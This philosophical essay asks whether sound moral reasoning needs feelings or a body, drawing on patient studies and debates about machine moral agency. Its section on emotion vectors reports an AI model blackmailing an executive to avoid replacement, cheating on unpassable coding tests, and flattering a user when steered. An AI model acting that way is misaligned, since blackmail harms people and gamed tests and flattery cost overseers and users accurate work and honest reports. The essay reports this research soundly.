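In pure autonomic failure, a rare disease that usually begins in middle age, people lose the nerves that speed up the heart, cause sweating and control other automatic responses. *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback of autonomic responses* (Heims et al., 2004) compared people with this disease with healthy people. The patients did as well as the healthy people on the Iowa Gambling Task and on tests of social understanding, recognising emotional faces and working out what other people were thinking. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions. The researchers thought this test might depend more on what a person feels, but said the result needed checking.

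This is another problem for the theory that people need a bodily warning to play the card game well. It is less clearly a problem for James, because hardly any of the tests measured how strongly the patients felt emotions, and the patients could still feel their muscles and faces.

Spinal injuries cut off more of the body. In 1966 the psychologist George Hohmann, who was paralysed himself, interviewed 25 men with spinal injuries. Many said that their anger and fear had become weaker, especially if the injury was high on the spine. Later studies have had mixed results. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) describes two of them. In a 1994 study, injured people reported less intense emotions and were worse at sensing their own heartbeat. In a 2015 study, people with complete injuries recognised emotional faces normally but had difficulty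 judging their own response to frightening or infuriating scenes. Lucci and colleagues warn that emotions can also change because of the upheaval in a person's life and the depression, anxiety and chronic pain that are common after such an injury. They suggest comparing these patients with people who have had a different life-changing operation, such as the removal of a breast.

Guadagni, Sarà and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive and Emotional Empathy in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury*, tested empathy in 20 injured people and 20 healthy ones, expecting the injured group to show less. Participants looked at pictures of people in happy, neutral and distressing scenes, and said how strongly they felt about the person and how calm or aroused the picture made them. The groups gave similar answers. The injured people also described themselves as better at seeing things from another person's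 perspective, scoring 24.6 against 21.2. The researchers suggest that injured people understand others more by thinking than by sharing feelings. That may be right, but their feelings for others seem to have survived the injury. Those who had been injured longer reported weaker responses to some pictures, but the study tested each person only once, so it can't show that anyone's feelings faded.

Most of these participants had incomplete injuries, with some sensation left. Even a complete break in the spinal cord leaves the vagus nerve intact, and it carries signals from the heart and gut to the brain by another route. In people with locked-in syndrome, damage to the brainstem prevents almost all movement, though they can often still feel their bodies. Pistoia, Conson and colleagues (2010), in *Impaired Conscious Recognition of Negative Facial Expressions in Patients with Locked-in Syndrome*,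 found that these patients had trouble recognising negative expressions on other people's faces. They concluded that we identify emotions partly by copying the faces that show them. The finding is about recognising emotions, and doesn't show that the patients cared less about other people.

Damage to the brain's representation of the body may matter more. *Attenuated sensitivity to the emotions of others by insular lesion* describes an earlier study of people with damage to the insula, a region that registers the body's internal state. These people found both pleasant and unpleasant pictures less arousing than other people did. But Damasio's group has described a man who lost his insula on both sides and still had ordinary feelings, so no single region seems essential.

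### Heartbeats and the majority

JuYoung Kim and Hackjin Kim connected bodily awareness with moral judgement more directly in 2025. They gave Korean students 48 moral dilemmas and recorded how often each student agreed with the majority. According to Dolan (2025), in *Your bodily awareness guides your morality, new neuroscience study suggests*, 30 students also counted their heartbeats without touching their pulse. Those who counted more accurately agreed with the majority more often. A separate group of 74 answered a questionnaire about bodily awareness instead. Among them, the direct link between awareness and agreement was not statistically robust, and the researchers connected the two only through patterns of brain activity. As Live Science's *Your moral compass is tied to how in tune you are* points out, they recorded this activity while the students were resting, not while they were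 deciding.

Kim and Kim suggest that the brain learns what others expect because quarrels use up energy, and that people who sense their bodies well learn this better. Their sample of thirty students is too small to establish this, and some people count heartbeats well only because they know roughly how fast hearts beat. Other results point to a smaller role for the heart. Tamura, Kobayashi and Ohira (2022), in *Interoceptive Accuracy Did Not Affect Moral Decision-Making*, found that people who sensed their heartbeat well made the same choices as others but differed in how much they regretted some of them. In *Cardiac signals increase decision caution in moral judgements of fairness*, 58 people judged offers of money that appeared either as the heart contracted or as it relaxed. The timing affected how quickly they answered but not whether they called the offer good or bad.

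Even a strong link with the majority's opinion would not show a link with sound reasoning. Kim stresses that the students didn't know what the others had chosen, so they weren't just giving in to pressure. But people can absorb mistaken values without being pressured. A boy in Huckleberry Finn's town who fully shared his neighbours' values would have reported Jim, who had escaped from slavery, without being asked.

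### Having once had a body

Everyone in these studies had spent years in a working body. Heims and colleagues suggest that this may have protected their patients, who had already learned how to behave with other people and whose brains could perhaps still represent reactions their bodies no longer had. So the evidence counts against the claim that adults need constant bodily feedback to care about others, but we can learn little from it about whether they needed a body to start caring.

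People born without some bodily feeling are better evidence on this. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied twelve people whose rare condition had kept them from ever feeling physical pain. They recognised pain in other people's faces about as well as anyone else did. When they only read about a painful accident, they tended to underestimate how much it would hurt, though the more empathic among them did so less. Kathleen Rives Bogart and David Matsumoto reported in 2010 that people born with paralysed faces recognised expressions as well as others did, which makes it doubtful that copying an expression is necessary for recognising it.

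These people lacked one kind of feeling, but they had been frightened, hungry and sad, and could use those experiences to understand someone in pain. Nobody could study a person who grew up without a body. It is also unclear why growing up in a body should itself be essential to caring. It gives people brains that respond to a stranger's distress, but if something else could produce the same responses, we would need a further argument to show that they didn't amount to caring.

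### Why should anyone else matter?

Jonas and Damasio hold that a creature cares how things go because it has to keep itself alive. If they are right, this explains why the cancer patient's illness matters to the patient, but not why it should matter to the nurse, whose own body is fine.

An organism can keep itself alive while treating others very badly. When food runs short, some cells of the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* release substances that burst their neighbours open, then feed on what spills out. Churchland's account of how mammals came to look after their young explains why some animals care about others, but that care is an addition to metabolism and doesn't follow from it. Likewise, if Man and Damasio's robot worked as they hope, it would care about a tear in its own skin, but someone would still have to give it a reason to care about harm to us.

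Jonas tried to deal with this in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He says that a newborn baby, just by breathing, makes a demand on everyone around it, and that anyone who looks at it will know they ought to take care of it. Most of us would agree, but Jonas is now asking us to see that the baby matters rather than deriving this from our need to keep ourselves alive. He has no argument to offer someone who looks at the baby and doesn't see it.

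### Audrey's two meals

Colombetti and Torrance look for the missing step in interactions between people. They build on Di Paolo and the philosopher Hanne De Jaegher's idea of *participatory sense-making*, in which people who interact create meanings that none of them would have created alone. For example, two strangers who meet in a narrow corridor may both step left, then both step right. Neither wants this, but each one's movement keeps it going. Colombetti and Torrance point out that even here the strangers take certain norms for granted, such as not pushing each other out of the way.

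They also think that we are aware of other people as feeling beings before we reflect on it. In an example they take from the philosopher Edith Stein, a hand resting on a table doesn't look to us like the book beside it, because we see the hand as something that can feel. From birth, people respond to one another's feelings. For example, when a nine-month-old girl grabs a toy with an excited "aaaah!", her mother wriggles her own shoulders for as long as the cry lasts and with as much energy.

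Their main moral example comes from a handbook for carers. Audrey has advanced dementia and can say only a few phrases. At lunch a care assistant spoons food into her mouth while looking out of the window, and Audrey's eyes move from side to side, searching for a face. Later an untrained volunteer pulls up a stool, brings her face close to Audrey's and slowly gives her sips of tea. Both women beam, and the volunteer strokes Audrey's cheek.

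Colombetti and Torrance conclude that we should judge the interaction and not only the individuals. In their view, Audrey's search for contact and the assistant's avoidance of it made each other worse, while she and the volunteer both produced the happiness over the tea. We should therefore be slower to blame the assistant and to give the volunteer all the credit. This correction is useful because a list of duties could easily miss what was wrong at lunch, since Audrey did get her meal. But the two women at lunch were not equally able to change what was happening, because the assistant could have turned her head, whereas Audrey couldn't leave or complain.

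The account still doesn't explain why Audrey should matter to the assistant. Colombetti and Torrance themselves stress that being connected to someone isn't always friendly. They say that envy and jealousy depend on awareness of another person's feelings, and that in antipathy we want to get away from the other person as a feeling being. A torturer must attend closely to what his victim feels. So we can be aware of others as feeling beings without being concerned for them. The obvious reason tea went better than lunch is that Audrey was happy and someone treated her as a person, but that makes tea better only if her happiness already counts.

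Colombetti and Torrance also suggest that interaction may be ethical in every respect, but call this "at best a conjecture". Even if it is true, an interaction that is ethical in the sense that we can judge it morally can still be cruel. We also have duties to people we never meet, such as the sicker children ahead of Sheri Summers on the waiting list. Their account does plausibly describe how people come to notice one another and learn to be moved, which supports the developmental claim.

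Métais and Villalobos (2020), in *Embodied ethics*, start from this account and draw on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas to describe what ethics is. Levinas held that another person's face makes a claim on me before I have decided anything, and that my responsibility doesn't rest on my own interests. This fits the example of Audrey's eyes at lunch very well. But if Levinas is right, morality begins with the other person's claim and not with an organism's concern for itself. Audrey's vulnerable body might then be what gives her a claim on us, but it would not follow that whoever responds to her must have a vulnerable body too.

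## Could a being without feelings reason soundly about morality?

The philosopher David Chalmers imagines conscious creatures that feel no pleasure, pain or emotion. He calls them Vulcans, after the logical aliens in *Star Trek*. They can see, hear and think, and they may have serious aims, such as advancing science or helping those around them. Chalmers uses them to argue that a being can matter morally even if it can't suffer. They are also a good test case for whether a being could reason well about right and wrong without feelings.

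On the broad definition, affect is any state that moves a creature toward a goal, so a Vulcan that wants to help people has affect even though nothing feels good or bad to it. If moral reasoning requires only this broad kind of affect, the Vulcan meets the requirement.

### A Vulcan on the ward

Suppose a Vulcan is changing the drip when the patient asks whether he will be home by spring. It knows what his scans show. It can see his hand on the bed rail, and if it has read about or watched enough patients, it can infer that he is afraid. It can work out that he would want time to arrange care for his wife, and that a lie would deprive him of that time. None of these steps obviously requires a feeling. The Vulcan also wouldn't feel the discomfort that kept some of the Italian nurses out of patients' rooms.

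A being without feelings might have more trouble noticing what matters. In a frightened patient's room, a human nurse may notice his hand before his slippers, his half-eaten lunch or the reading on the drip, because another person's fear is alarming. A Vulcan would have to learn to look for signs of fear, as a radiologist learns to spot a faint shadow on a scan without being upset by it. But radiologists learn this because people care about cancer, and somebody would have to teach the Vulcan that frightened people are worth looking for.

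It is also unclear what would motivate the Vulcan to choose its answer carefully. Wanting its patients to fare well would be enough, and Chalmers allows Vulcans to have moral goals. Hume would call that goal a calm passion, and Kant would say that reason alone could have supplied it. The example can't settle which of them is right, because Chalmers just stipulates his Vulcans' goals. A Vulcan without this goal could make all the same inferences and go on changing the drip.

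The human nurse reaches a good verdict, understands why it is right, and is *answerable* for it, meaning that the patient or his daughter can fairly ask her to explain herself, and blame or forgive her. These three things are easy to confuse, but they can occur separately. A pupil who copies from a clever neighbour gets the right answer without understanding it. A bright eight-year-old may understand why a lie would hurt the patient, but nobody would hold her responsible for his care. Sound moral reasoning requires good verdicts and understanding, but it doesn't obviously require answerability. An anonymous pamphlet against slavery could be very well reasoned even if nobody could ever hold its author answerable.

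### Sharkey's argument in four steps

Vulcans are imaginary, but people already build machines that make decisions affecting others. Sharkey (2020), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, uses Churchland's account of how caring grew out of mammals' attachment to their young to argue that such machines lack what morality needs. Existing robots have no living bodies, so they can't feel pain or care about themselves, let alone extend that care to others. Danaher (2019), in *Should we create artificial moral agents?*, reconstructs her argument roughly as follows:

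1. Nobody can be an explicit moral agent without second-personal emotions, such as empathy, shame, regret and resentment.
2. Only something made of living matter can have such emotions.
3. Robots cannot be made of living matter.
4. So robots cannot be explicit moral agents.

The term "explicit" comes from the philosopher James Moor. A cash machine that hands over the right amount is only an implicit ethical agent, because its designers built the honesty in. An explicit agent represents ethical considerations and acts on them in a variety of situations. This definition doesn't include emotion, so the first premise needs other support. The evidence about people provides some, but the nurse who is too tired to feel anything can still apply a rule against lying.

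The premise is more plausible if "moral agent" means someone answerable for their actions. As Strawson pointed out, people hold one another to account largely through resentment and guilt, and it would be odd to reproach something that could never feel guilty. Sharkey also asks how a robot without guilt or regret could reflect on what it had done and change its behaviour. Machines can adjust after an error without regret, but they need some standard for what counts as an error. A person may realise through guilt that she has done wrong, even when nobody else has noticed. A robot would have to get its standard for error from its designers or work it out for itself.

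Danaher doubts the second and third premises. He sees no necessary connection between biology and emotion. Living creatures, he says, are very complicated biochemical machines, and he compares the belief that emotion requires biology to the old idea that a vital force separates living things from everything else. The comparison is a little unfair, because someone can hold that emotion depends on metabolism, as Jonas did, without believing in a mysterious force. But they would still have to explain what metabolism contributes that nothing else could. If functionalists are right that an emotion is whatever state plays a certain role, metabolism contributes nothing essential.

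The third premise may already be false. In 2020, American researchers assembled tiny moving machines from the cells of frog embryos. If these count as robots, robots can be made of living matter. But nobody thinks they feel resentment, so this wouldn't bring anyone much closer to building a moral agent.

Danaher's version also claims more than Sharkey mostly does. Sharkey writes about existing robots and admits she can't prove that later ones won't be conscious. She recommends keeping robots out of roles that require moral understanding, such as minding children. This advice doesn't depend on the second or third premise, as long as the available robots lack that understanding.

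### Does understanding harm take having been hurt?

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that algorithms can't act for moral reasons because they feel nothing. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a person but with no experiences, and Véliz thinks an algorithm is a functional version of one. In her view, we can understand what it means to inflict pain only if we know from experience what pain is. She also argues that acting for moral reasons requires valuing something, which a being without feelings can't do. An algorithm's "values" are, on her account, at most items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

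A Vulcan has experiences, which a zombie doesn't, but neither knows what pain is like. The closest human cases are the people Danziger studied, who had never felt physical pain and tended to underestimate how much an accident would hurt when they only read about it. This gives Véliz some support, since these people seem to have weighed harm less accurately. But unlike a Vulcan, they had felt fear and sadness.

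A Vulcan would have to rely on what people told it about pain. A nurse who has never had a kidney stone can give pain relief based on how the patient rates his pain, without recalling a similar pain of her own. The Vulcan could also ask people which of two pains they would choose, and what they would give up to avoid either. So a lack of experience needn't stop it from reaching good verdicts about harm.

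The Vulcan's understanding would still have a gap. Suppose a sceptic told it that pain is only a signal, like a fuel gauge, and isn't bad. Someone who has been in pain knows what is wrong with this. The Vulcan could reply only that nearly everyone who has felt pain disagrees. That is a good reply, and we accept plenty of reasoning that relies on other people's expertise. But the Vulcan would know that pain is bad without fully grasping why, and Véliz seems right to that extent.

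Her further claim, that a being without feelings can't value anything, is harder to accept. A Vulcan might spend years looking after patients, give up other projects to do it, and defend the choice when challenged. We could still refuse to call this valuing, but we would need a reason other than the Vulcan's lack of feeling.

### A father on life support

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues that a machine could have excellent information and still be unable to do ethics. He asks us to imagine Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma after a car accident. With aggressive treatment, Zack would probably live another ten years in poorer health. Without it, he would probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher but has left no instructions, and Adam loves him. Adam consults a phone app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethics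 experts would advise, follows its advice, and sleeps soundly.

Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of paying off a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a trusted mechanic decide how to repair his car. Both men choose sensibly, and they can tell themselves so if the advice turns out to be wrong. Adam can't excuse himself in this way, because any remorse will be about *his* decision. Sparrow concludes that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person, whereas in principle anyone could do Brian's sum for him.

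The example shows a fault in Adam, but not necessarily in the app. If he had asked a wise aunt, obeyed her without thinking and slept soundly, he would have been just as shallow. If he had used the app to find considerations he had missed, then lain awake weighing them, we would have little to criticise. So the case shows that Adam can't hand over his responsibility, but it leaves open whether the app's advice was well reasoned.

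Sparrow's second argument, which he takes from the philosopher Raimond Gaita, is that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. Suppose one of the nurse's colleagues says that the patient deserves the truth, and the nurse knows that doctors lied to this colleague about her dying mother. The colleague's words will probably carry more weight than the same sentence in a textbook, because she knows the harm such a lie does and isn't speaking lightly.

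But her history might matter only as evidence that she understands the situation and is sincere. The same reasons would be just as good in a textbook. Sparrow grants that anyone can explain a moral theory usefully, though he thinks such advice often fails to move people. That is a serious limitation if we want someone to turn to in a crisis, but it doesn't show that only someone who has lived a human life can reason soundly.

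### Learning kindness from examples

A machine would still have to learn what to notice. Graff (2024), in *Ethics and Information Technology*, argues that neither rules nor examples could teach it enough. He gives the example of a healthcare robot deciding whether to alert a patient's family. The right choice depends on such things as whether the patient is thinking clearly and whether his relatives are loving or overbearing. A programmer could tell the robot to alert relatives who show appropriate concern, but people show concern through tone of voice, the timing of visits and countless other things. The programmer would then need more rules to define what counts as appropriate.

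Machines can learn from cases instead. Sharkey describes an early system, built by Michael and Susan Anderson and a colleague, that learned when a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment. It derived a rule from cases that people had already judged. The worker should challenge the refusal if it isn't fully the patient's own decision and accepting it would either harm him or deprive him of a great benefit. This rule is sensible, but someone still has to judge whether a frightened patient's refusal is fully his own.

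Graff thinks learning from examples has a deeper problem, because a machine doesn't share what Wittgenstein called our form of life. It may get every example right and then go wrong in a new case, like Wittgenstein's pupil who was told to keep adding 2 and wrote 1,004 after 1,000. Graff therefore distinguishes having done the right thing so far from *moral competence*, a reliable ability to do it in new situations. He expects machines to achieve this competence only in restricted areas where sensitivity to new situations matters less.

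This seems a good reason to be cautious, but it isn't an argument that feeling is necessary. People may share our reactions partly because they have similar emotions, but an argument from shared reactions would also exclude an alien with strong emotions whose reactions were very different from ours. And a Vulcan raised among humans and corrected by them for twenty years might extend our examples to new cases much as we do.

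### Does an unselfish reasoner need empathy?

The psychologist Bertram Malle is more hopeful about machines. As Sharkey reports, he thinks a morally competent robot would need a moral vocabulary, a system of norms, and the ability to judge, decide and explain itself. He suggests that it could detect norm violations without emotions. He also thinks a robot with no selfish tendencies would need less empathy than a person does. People's own goals often conflict with what they owe others, and empathy helps keep their selfishness in check. The robot might still have to behave in a caring way for people to trust it.

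Psychopathic offenders give nearly ordinary answers to moral questions, which is some evidence that detecting violations of moral norms doesn't require normal concern for others. But a robot that learned its norms in Huckleberry Finn's town would have detected a violation when Huck hid Jim, who had escaped slavery. To reason soundly, the robot would also have to consider whether the norm was good.

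The point about selfishness is true but incomplete. The nurse is tempted to lie partly to spare herself a scene, and a Vulcan wouldn't have that motive. But people also harm others without gaining anything, because they don't notice or don't care, and a reasoner with no selfish motives could do the same. Empathy makes people notice others they might otherwise ignore, and an unselfish reasoner would still need something to do that.

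The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made a similar case for military robots. They wouldn't need to protect themselves, and he thinks designers could leave out emotions that cloud soldiers' judgement. The campaigner Bonnie Docherty replies that compassion also holds soldiers back from killing when they shouldn't. Both are probably right about soldiers. They disagree about whether rules could replace the restraint that compassion provides. One rule of engagement in Kosovo allowed soldiers to fire on someone who was "about to commit an act which endangers life", and to apply it they had to judge a stranger's intentions in seconds.

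Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, go further than Malle. They begin with John Rawls's account of a person as someone with two moral powers, a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. A conception of the good is roughly a set of ends pursued for their own sake, and for Rawls it normally includes the good of other people the person is attached to. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, so a machine that felt nothing could in principle be a person and make claims on us. They don't think that today's systems have these powers, or that improving the systems will produce them automatically. One requirement is persistence, because a person exercises the two powers over a whole life, and a conversation with a chatbot may last only minutes.

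On this view, a Vulcan could have the patient's good as one of its goals, revise its plans when he needed something else, and judge fairly between him and his daughter. Véliz would answer that it didn't really care. But if the Vulcan gave the patient's fear its proper weight, and kept doing so when nobody was watching, her objection couldn't be about how well it reasoned.

However, Rawls designed his account for politics and deliberately avoided controversial claims about the mind, so it is unsurprising that his definition of a person doesn't mention feeling. The definition leaves open what a being needs in order to have ends, and sentimentalists will say that the being must care about something in a way that can hurt.

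### What "desperation" does to a language model

Malle's picture of a machine without selfish tendencies also fits current systems less well than it fitted the robots of 2015. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. Such a model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. Its developers then train it to answer as a helpful assistant.

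The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" or "desperate". They averaged the model's internal activity as it processed each emotion's stories, then subtracted the average across all the emotions. They called the result an *emotion vector*. The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user mentions taking a painkiller, for example, activity along the "afraid" vector rises as the dose becomes dangerous, even if nothing else in the message changes.

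To find out whether the vectors affect the model's behavior, Sofroniew and colleagues *steered* it by adding a vector to its internal activity or subtracting one. In one test, the model acted as an email assistant at an invented company. The emails revealed that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that, without steering, an early version of the model used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. The version Anthropic released rarely does this. In another test, the researchers had the model write programs for seven tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, and counted how often it cheated.

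| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | About 70% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | About 65% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | About 5% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | About 10% |

The added vector was small, only 5% as large as the model's typical internal activity in the blackmail test and up to 10% in the cheating test. When the researchers steered the model toward "desperate", it sometimes cheated without any sign of agitation in what it wrote. Steering it away from "nervous" also made blackmail more common, and its written reasoning then contained fewer moral reservations.

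Kinder emotions also caused problems. A user wrote that their paintings predicted disasters and asked for the model's opinion. Its usual reply politely suggested that these were coincidences. Strengthening the "loving" vector led it to praise the user's "extraordinary intuition", while weakening the vector made it reject the idea more bluntly than usual. The nurse on the cancer ward faces a similar choice between comfort and truth. If she were warm but not honest, she would promise the patient that he will spend the spring at home.

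Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions, and stress that this doesn't imply that the model feels anything. They studied a single model, and their experiments mostly measured its conduct. Still, the results make it hard to claim that this model reasons without anything like emotion, because patterns learned from human emotion affect what it does and can make its conduct worse as well as better.

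### Functional emotion and character

Nobody would trust a nurse who told patients the truth on calm days and blackmailed them on desperate ones. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that functional emotions don't amount to character, which she understands, following Aristotle, as a stable organisation of dispositions to feel and respond. She thinks that character also requires:

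- *Regulatory embodiment*. Something must be at stake for the system itself. A program can ignore a sentence about a low battery, but it can't ignore a battery that has run out.
- *Temporal continuity*. What happens to the system must change how it responds later. Looking up an old conversation in a file isn't enough.
- *An integrated self-model*. The system must treat certain commitments as its own across different situations, and a new instruction must not be able to simply replace them.

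Current models lack these or have them only in part. A model may represent fear, for instance, while writing about a frightened character in a novel. Zare accepts that it may have inherited the relations among fear, anger and shame from human writing without having an emotional life.

She also explains how good answers can hide bad judgement. In her model, an agent's action depends on its internal state, *x*, and on *ĉ*, its estimate of the real situation, *c*. On the ward, *c* includes the patient's grip on the bed rail. Two nurses might have the same policy of telling frightened patients the truth gently, but if one overlooks his grip, her *ĉ* leaves out his fear. A questionnaire that describes him as frightened gives both nurses the same *ĉ*, so their answers can't show which of them would have noticed his fear.

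Zare proposes tests that might distinguish a system disposed to respond well from one that has learned only to satisfy its evaluators. Researchers could disturb a system's internal state for a while, stop, and see whether it went back to responding well without reminders. They would compare it with a system of the second kind that had behaved equally well before the test. Returning to the old pattern wouldn't be enough by itself, because a cruel disposition can be just as stable as a kind one.

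Zare's conditions seem reasonable for character, but sound reasoning may not need all of them. Someone with severe amnesia might reason well about a moral problem this afternoon, even if she won't remember it tomorrow. The requirement that something be at stake for the system comes from theories on which emotion helps to regulate a body. Zare says she has argued for her conditions but has not shown that they are necessary. They are more convincing as conditions for relying on someone over many years.

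### Good answers from language models

Sharkey wrote in 2017 that no artificial system had come anywhere near moral competence. Her examples included small robots that stopped other robots from falling into a hole but sometimes dithered between two that needed rescuing at once. Her remark is now out of date as a description of the quality of machines' answers.

In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to rate advice on moral dilemmas from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column *The Ethicist*, and from the language model GPT-4o. On average, the raters found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. This shows that the model could write advice that people found convincing. But the raters may have been responding partly to its fluent and tactful style, and they wouldn't have to live with the consequences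 of the advice.

In the same year, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues gave several models dilemmas and compared their answers with those of ordinary Americans. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models gave more altruistic answers than people did. But most of the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, so their advice could reverse when only the wording changed. Such a model might say "no" when the nurse asked whether to tell the patient the truth, and "no" again when she asked whether to keep it from him.

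This is the kind of odd generalisation that Graff worries about. A model can give excellent answers to familiar questions and then make a mistake that almost no person would make. The researchers traced the tendency to the training that turns a model into a chatbot, which suggests that different training could remove it. The models they tested are also several generations old now. We can't tell from either study whether the lack of felt emotion contributed to the models' successes or mistakes.

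### Values learned from people who feel

Even a language model that passed every test of moral competence wouldn't show that values can arise without affect. It would have learned from novels, court judgments, letters and other texts by people who had felt fear, shame, gratitude and love, and who had already noticed what matters morally and put it into words. Human judgements of good and bad answers also shape much of a model's later training.

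The comparison isn't exact, because a language model can answer questions that nobody has asked before. But it still starts from what people have written. To show that values can arise without affect, researchers would need a system that came to treat others' suffering as a reason to help without learning from creatures that suffer. Removing every sentence about morality or emotion from the system's training text wouldn't be enough, because words such as "wound", "home" and "rescue" also reflect much of what people care about.

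If a language model reasoned soundly about morality, this could support the narrower claim that something without feelings can understand and apply values that creatures with feelings have already worked out. That would count against the view that no one can make a sound moral judgement without feeling something. But we would first have to know that the model has no feelings, and Sofroniew and colleagues leave that question open.
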